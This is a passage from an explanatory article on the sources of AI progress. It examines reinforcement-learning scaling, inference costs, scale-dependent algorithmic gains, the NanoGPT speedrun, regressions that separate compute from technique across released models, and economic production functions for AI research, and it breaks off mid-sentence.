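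Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, calculating one part of the model with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised its final performance, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. Many other popular changes helped the model approach the ceiling faster but hardly raised it. A method that looks best in a short test can therefore perform worse than others in a long training run.

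Their forecasts worked well over a limited range. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Most of their experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and a simpler one in which performance rises by a fixed amount with each multiplication of compute. Both fitted the existing results closely and reliably predicted mathematics performance at up to twice the compute, but coding and planning results were noisier. The ceiling usually appears only late in training, and many runs end before then. Forecasting a doubling is useful to a laboratory in the middle of a run, but an investor can't use it to predict the effect of 1,000 times the compute.

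### Paying for longer answers

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at greater length, which raises the cost of every answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most of the gains come from this longer reasoning. He compared two charts OpenAI had published showing how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute at answering time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

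At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The successor model, o3, roughly fitted this pattern. The score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute that began with o1.

Ord attributed the rapid progress of early reasoning models to how little compute their reinforcement learning used at first. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the first stage of training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 units. Once the two stages use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when reinforcement learning could deliver gains for little extra compute was nearly over.

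Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers are often the cheaper way to improve results, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had few data points. Epoch AI also notes that in Khatri's experiments the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost, so its early charts may understate what a careful laboratory could achieve later.

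The objection weakens Ord's exchange rate more than his point about costs. Better methods can get more improvement from the extra compute, but once reinforcement learning makes up half the cost of training, a tenfold increase in it is expensive regardless.

The accuracy gained from longer answers does become cheaper with time. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, distilled models. A laboratory that wants the best available model has to pay the high price now instead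 of waiting for it to fall.

### Methods that need large runs

The experiments described so far kept methods fixed while increasing compute. But most development compute goes into searching for better methods, and a laboratory might hope to save compute by searching on small models. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a laboratory can learn from small models.

One study used ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements it tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of language model that was common before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

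This was far below the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that a 2024 study led by Anson Ho had estimated from published models. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to a typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave these gains:

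- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla division between model size and data
- 2.6 times from improvements that help about equally at every scale

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360 times. The first two items account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20 times. A company that increases its training compute therefore also gets more from methods it already knows, and some of the progress that seems to come from clever researchers actually comes from larger runs.

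Small experiments can miss valuable ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. It brings minimal benefit to small models but helps large ones, where memory is a serious constraint. A laboratory that tested it only on small models might have rejected it.

The figure of 3,360 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training one takes about 10^17 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain. They found that the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents by 25%. But they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and they tested no improvements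 in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may be responsible for most software progress.

Their estimate of a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, comes from earlier studies and is also disputed. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* objected that such studies understate the gain unless they give each kind of model its own best balance of size and data.

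### The choice of baseline

A method's measured gain also depends on the method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything in that time, because the transformer's advantage widens as the models grow. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

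Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this problem is small in practice. He asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software while the supply of chips stayed almost constant. If methods become valuable only through larger runs, such improvement would be slower than past progress suggests. Davidson agrees that the effect would slow improvement, but thinks that companies compare each model with their own recent methods instead of a design from 2012.

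He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 at constant compute, which is less than 3.3 but still most of the apparent improvement.

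The argument is sound if companies measure progress this way, which Davidson says is his guess. Nobody has published the comparison he describes for a frontier model, and he asks companies to release the data. The comparison would be especially useful for deciding whether to fund more research when chips are scarce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress.

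### A public contest at small scale

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what a search for better methods can achieve when each experiment is cheap. Contestants compete to train a language model to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model had 124 million parameters at the start of the contest. METR (2026) analyzed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of a run fell from $12 to about 40 cents.

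Most of this came from fairly simple work. METR classified each record by how original its idea was, and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold speedup. One record gained 30% mainly by adopting a newly released software library. Contestants also benefited from research that others had already done:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 times |
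| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times |

The contest's true cost is therefore higher than the price of a run, which leaves out the research behind the imported ideas and the contestants' time. In a later analysis covering 82 records and a 33-fold speedup, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If this rate held throughout, the whole speedup took about 5,600 hours of work, or more than $800,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. The estimate is very uncertain, but labor probably cost far more than any record-setting run.

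Some discoveries from the speedrun have proved useful in much larger models. Developers later used Muon, an optimizer that one contestant introduced in the third record, to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks may work only for tiny models. The contest also rewards faster software, which saves time without reducing the number of FLOP, so a 31-fold speedup does not mean a 31-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency.

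Four of the records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR found the agents' ideas shallow or moderate, though not clearly different from recent human ones. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR (2026) cautions that successes are more likely to be reported and that the size of agents' contributions is hard to compare with human effort.

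The AI company Prime Intellect ran larger trials on a separate track of the contest, where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that performed about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time. Finding that improvement took thousands of times as much compute as one training run, even though the model is tiny.

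Prime Intellect later compared more models, starting from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, got down to 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, so the first day saved almost as many steps as the next 7.7 days.

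## Comparisons of released models: compute against technique

Released models provide evidence at full scale, which most training experiments don't reach. But a newer model usually combines more compute, better methods and different data, so researchers have to separate their effects statistically.

### One equation for 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download, and the team added well-known closed models. It compared them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. It then fitted this equation:

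ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + βc × log10(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. On the right, β0 is a constant and c is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other terms divide up the credit:

- βc is the gain from ten times the compute.
- δ is shared progress, the advantage of all models from one period over equally large models from an earlier one. There are three periods of nine months to a year.
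- ν is the developer's own technique, or "secret sauce". It is a fixed advantage that appears in all of a developer's models.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

Comparing a small and a large model that one developer released in the same period helps to estimate βc, and comparing equally large models that it released a year apart helps to estimate δ. The regression uses all such comparisons at once.

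Mertens and colleagues found that βc was 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79 = 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which rise to 2.2 to 1, or a score of about 69%. A model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which rise to 8.8 to 1, or about 90%. Given the standard error of 0.19, the model at 50% could plausibly reach anything from 60% to 76%.

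The formula M = 10^(δ/βc) converts the other terms into compute. For the last period δ was 0.692, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5. Matching a typical model of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the growth is roughly 3.5 times a year.

That figure is less convincing because the estimate for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period. A change in the mix of models on the leaderboard seems a more likely explanation than the literal reading, which is that shared progress arrived all at once and then stopped.

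### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues studied the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
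| Total | +2.5 |

Added compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 did worse than its size, date and developer would predict, which canceled the gains from better methods. Mertens and colleagues also calculated the share of each model's score that was due to compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. They summarize this as 80–90% at the frontier. These shares depend on what level of compute is counted as zero, so the changes in the table are easier to interpret.

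Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. It accounts for more of the gap between the two top models because their recorded compute differs by a factor of nearly 5,000, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

### The compute figures are doubtful

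The factor of 5,000 depends on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI never published the actual number. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and data estimates for 16 models, most of them closed, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain.

This one is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI put the upper end of its range for GPT-4.5 at 100,000 H100 chips running for 165 days. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the fastest kind it offers for training. Even if every chip had run at that speed without a pause, the total would have been:

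100,000 × 165 × 86,400 seconds × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP

A more realistic case is 70,000 chips running for 120 days at 30% of their 16-bit speed, which gives about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same βc, compute's contribution then falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and 1.9 is about three-quarters of the improvement.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect models and still found that compute contributed most. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 of the rise from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. Their table lists the total rise as 2.5, but the two models' scores imply about 1.8.

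The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is also too high. The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported could have delivered at most 2 × 10^25. The error probably comes from applying the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI's estimate for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to a post discussed below. If V3 used about as much, compute explains only 0.5 of the 1.8, less than a third.

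These corrections are rough because better data would also change βc, and only a new fit could show by how much. If strong models used less compute than the dataset records, the true effect of compute is probably steeper than 0.79, which would restore some of compute's share.

The effect of compute also differs by model size. βc was 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers, against 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. For the larger models, the same regression puts shared progress at 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51-fold, roughly 11-fold a year. Errors in compute figures tend to flatten a slope, so 0.47 may be too low. But the larger models matter most for the frontier, and among them compute counts for less and methods for more than the headline estimate suggests.

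The data are also limited because the 770 leaderboard models come from only 211 base models, so many are variants with the same training compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't count the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, scale accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor. On a second benchmark, the hardest problems in the mathematics set MATH, compute explained 75% of the early frontier score and 73% of the later one, and shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

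Compute clearly mattered a great deal up to early 2025, since even by the corrected estimate, GPT-4.5 used over 250 times as much as Llama 2. The 80–90% figure is much less certain.

### When distillation passes for technique

Estimates of developers' own technique vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low, for the same reason that its compute figure is too high.

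Microsoft's advantage needs a different explanation. Its Phi models are small and were trained largely on synthetic data, meaning text written by other AI models. The regression counts only the small model's own compute, so help from a larger model looks like better technique. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute would make its developers' method look more than 30 times as efficient.

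The regression can barely measure technique at the leading closed laboratories. It estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error allows anything from a fifth as efficient to over 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. These companies may have excellent private methods that the dataset is too small to detect.

Even models from the same developer differ a lot. After allowing for date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On the mathematics benchmark the gap was 186-fold. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in method, since some experiments work better than others. Some also comes from tuning for a particular benchmark and from errors in the compute figures. An outsider therefore can't infer much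 about a developer's skill from a single release.

The effect of technique is easier to see below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a corrected score of 15% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction in compute was close to 8,000-fold. A company can match an old capability cheaply by using better methods and other people's models, but a company trying to build the world's best model has no stronger one to copy.

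### Why estimates of yearly efficiency run from 3 to 60

The same difference between leading and following explains much of the disagreement about how fast algorithmic efficiency rises.

The 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which found the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier, estimated that efficiency grew about threefold a year. It covered only the first stage of training, on text, and assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any moment. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho called that assumption clearly false. He reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

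Ho and colleagues took a different route in 2025. They first compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share methods and data, so that only compute differed. This gave them k, the effect of compute on capability. Whatever compute couldn't explain in the improvement of the best models, they attributed to better methods. On their scale, methods added 0.297 units a year and k was 0.168, so efficiency grew by:

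e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

Small errors in k change the result greatly because k is in the exponent, and k was estimated from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold growth a year. The third implies twentyfold growth, because compute seemed to help less in that generation, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues could not find the reason for the difference.

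The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each level on a composite benchmark index, the author recorded which models had set a new low for training compute and fitted a line through them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives a 57-fold fall.

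The average depends heavily on one of the nine capability levels that received any weight. At that level, the required compute fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached it first, after a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. Leaving out this level lowers the average from 57 to about 25. In reply to a critic, MIRI's author removed only Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer estimate.

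| Estimate | What it follows | Growth per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Language models of 2012–2023, first stage of training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The best models at release, without distilled ones | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | The cheapest models at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 |

The stated range for MIRI belongs to its author's overall guess of 20 times a year.

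Most of the gap between 3 and 60 has identifiable causes. MIRI's figure includes distilled models, and a company that follows others can learn from their outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable. The figure also includes gains from reinforcement learning, which the 2024 study left out. It uses results from reasoning models at their highest effort, so some compute that has only shifted from training to answering looks like a saving. In one of MIRI's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a model that the company had released 7.5 months earlier and trained with ten times the compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Newer developers may also have tuned their models for the benchmarks in the index.

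MIRI's estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon others will match today's best model. As its author acknowledges, it doesn't show how fast a leading laboratory's best model would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

Several sources give lower numbers for the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree: Epoch AI's finding that required compute halves every eight months, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3x a year from the falling price of using models. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the last estimate concerns inference. In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He admits that his number might change from day to day.

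Ho also gives a reason to doubt the estimate of 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He points to better training data and to the scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested, whose gains can easily look like the effect of time in a regression.

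The share of frontier progress attributed to scale depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, larger runs account for 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it grows sixfold, they account for 47%, and if tenfold, 41%. Ho and colleagues get a similar answer from capability scores. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. The range around that figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so either scale or better methods could account for most of the gain.

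### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Those calculations assume that the best models are also the largest, which often wasn't true after 2023. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied the size of the largest runs by more than 50 over that period.

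Ho and colleagues' scores allow a rough test. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on their scale and o3 scored 2.51, a gain of 0.91. With k = 0.168, three times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 3 = 0.18, about a fifth of the gain. The highest of the three values for k raises this to about a quarter. The rest came from better methods and data, and from the extra compute that o3 uses when it answers.

GPT-5 is an even clearer case. It scored 2.65 on the same scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, which is about a normal year's progress in the six months between their releases. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

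The explanation is post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, with post-training spending fixed at $2 million, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train by spending $20 million on pre-training.

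OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the size. Epoch AI argues that this would have needed more experiments, more specialized training problems and more time than OpenAI had. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

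GPT-5 is strong evidence that a better model doesn't need a larger final run, but much weaker evidence that compute matters less, because OpenAI's research spending was rising at the same time. Epoch AI cites projections in which the company's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Comparing only final runs therefore attributes to technique some of the improvement that came from compute OpenAI used for experiments. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on the outputs of larger models, and Epoch AI notes that there is no agreement on whether to count those models' compute as well.

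Like Ord, Epoch AI expected the saving to last only while post-training was a small part of the cost. So it forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

The forecast seems to have been right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The run used Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which are faster than the H100s used to train GPT-4.5. The increase in compute remains unknown because it also depends on how long the run lasted, which can't be inferred from the number of chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attributes the model to years of research as well as large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning.

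### Faster progress since 2024

Capability sped up when the best models stopped growing quickly, whereas one would expect it to have slowed if training compute were the main driver. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier on their scale, which uses the same method as the ECI, and let the computer choose where they met. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons show a similar change, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four.

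When Ho and colleagues ran the two-line test on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. A later analysis, from April 2026, is more convincing. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the following months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a single straight line since 2023 predicted less accurately than separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

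Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them much for this setting. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers during reinforcement learning, so the faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to grade. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

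The timing suggests that a new method was the trigger, but that method made additional compute useful where it had previously achieved little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. Models also began to use more compute for each answer. A regression whose only compute term covers the whole training run would attribute most of the resulting improvement to technique.

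An apparent second acceleration in spring 2026 may have had more to do with scale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale put it roughly on the existing trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers chance or an unusually large increase in training compute the most plausible explanations. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If the increase in compute was the reason, Anthropic brought forward later gains and would need another increase of the same size to repeat them.

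## Economic estimates: how research output responds to researchers and compute

A laboratory that wants better methods can hire researchers, give them more chips for experiments, or do both. Comparing released models can't show which works better, because staff and compute grew at the same time. Economists approach such problems with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. They fit its constants to past data, then use it to estimate cases nobody has tried, such as ten times the staff with the same chips. The estimate depends on the form of the formula as well as the data.

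### Returns to research effort

Most studies start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI research it becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort (for now a single number), and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The other two symbols describe why research gets less productive:

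- λ sets the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of the work overlaps.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same effort produces growth only half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.

Efficiency grows at a steady rate when research effort rises just fast enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find. This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so efficiency grows r = λ/β times as fast as effort. Economists call r the returns to research effort. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. If r is 0.25, effort has to rise 16-fold to double efficiency.

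Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and a laboratory's research effort and efficiency both triple every year. If the laboratory then gets ten times the effort it had planned for this year and every later year, progress is at first 10^0.5 = 3.2 times as fast. Efficiency rises 11-fold in the first year instead of threefold, but only 4.9-fold in the second, because the laboratory has used up the easier ideas sooner. Growth keeps falling back toward threefold a year, and the laboratory eventually has ten times the efficiency it would otherwise have had. The extra effort speeds up progress temporarily and gives the laboratory a lasting lead, but growth stays faster only if effort also grows faster.

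*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors, 2020) measured these returns for the United States. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold. Dividing productivity's annual growth rate by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.27, close to the paper's own estimate of 0.32.

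In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the data and got about 0.25. They also found that the data can't separate λ from β. Productivity and effort both rose so steadily that 67 years of figures hold about as much information on the two constants as three independent observations. This makes it hard to estimate what extra researchers would achieve next year, because the immediate speed-up depends on λ alone. The data couldn't rule out a λ of zero, at which extra effort makes no difference.

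Software research seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes estimates for five fields, which the table compares with the US figures.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Spending on intellectual property, divided by wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes to the program | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
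| Computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Number of authors publishing relevant papers | Median above 1 in each field, but not statistically distinguishable from 1 |

The chess figure comes from Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The standard error gives a range for r of about 0.5 to 1.1. Each of the other four fields had only one data point, an average rate of improvement over several years, so those estimates depend heavily on assumptions. "Efficiency" also refers to different things in different fields, such as training compute in computer vision and the amount of experience a program needs in reinforcement learning.

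Estimates of returns also depend on how the input is measured. Erdil and colleagues point out that an analyst could count only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes the returns look lower.

### Combining researchers with compute

Counting only people can also make the returns look too high. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.6. But if research compute quadrupled every year and mattered as much as the researchers did, total effort grew 2.8-fold and r is only about 1.1. The estimates for AI therefore need a formula for R that includes both inputs. The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

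R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

K is research compute and L is the number of researchers, both expressed as multiples of their present amounts, so each starts at 1. The weight w is the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^w × L^(1 − w).

Take equal weights (w = 0.5), leave compute unchanged and hire ten times the staff. With σ = 1, research effort rises to 10^0.5 = 3.2 times its old amount. With σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43 and 10^−0.43 is 0.37, so effort rises to:

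(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37)^(−2.33) ≈ 2.4

As staff increases, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and effort approaches a limit of 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5, which it cannot exceed without more compute.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the staff | 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

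The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute makes a moderate difference when only one of them grows tenfold, and an enormous difference when only one grows a thousandfold. If both grow tenfold, research effort grows tenfold at any elasticity.

Equal weights probably overstate the contribution of staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company chooses its inputs to minimize costs, each input's weight should equal its share of the research budget. Frontier laboratories spend more on compute than on staff. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, ten times the staff multiplies effort by only 2.2, while ten times the compute multiplies it by 4.6. If σ is 0.7, the multipliers are 1.7 and 3.5, and even unlimited staff can't raise effort above 2.6 times its present level.

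The parallelization penalty reduces these gains further, because the speed of progress depends on R^λ. With equal weights and an assumed λ of 0.5, multiplying staff by ten makes progress 1.8 times as fast if σ is 1, and about 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.7. Multiplying both inputs by ten makes it 3.2 times as fast. The λ of 0.5 is only an illustration, but Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

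The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if research labor is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, so a laboratory that hires ten times as many people of lower ability should expect a smaller gain in research output than these figures suggest.

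### Two opposite estimates from the same laboratories

The only direct estimate of σ for frontier laboratories comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and studied how the companies responded to changing prices. Chips became far cheaper for the work they did, while wages rose. If compute can easily replace researchers, a laboratory should react by using much more compute per person. For a company that minimizes its costs, the CES function implies:

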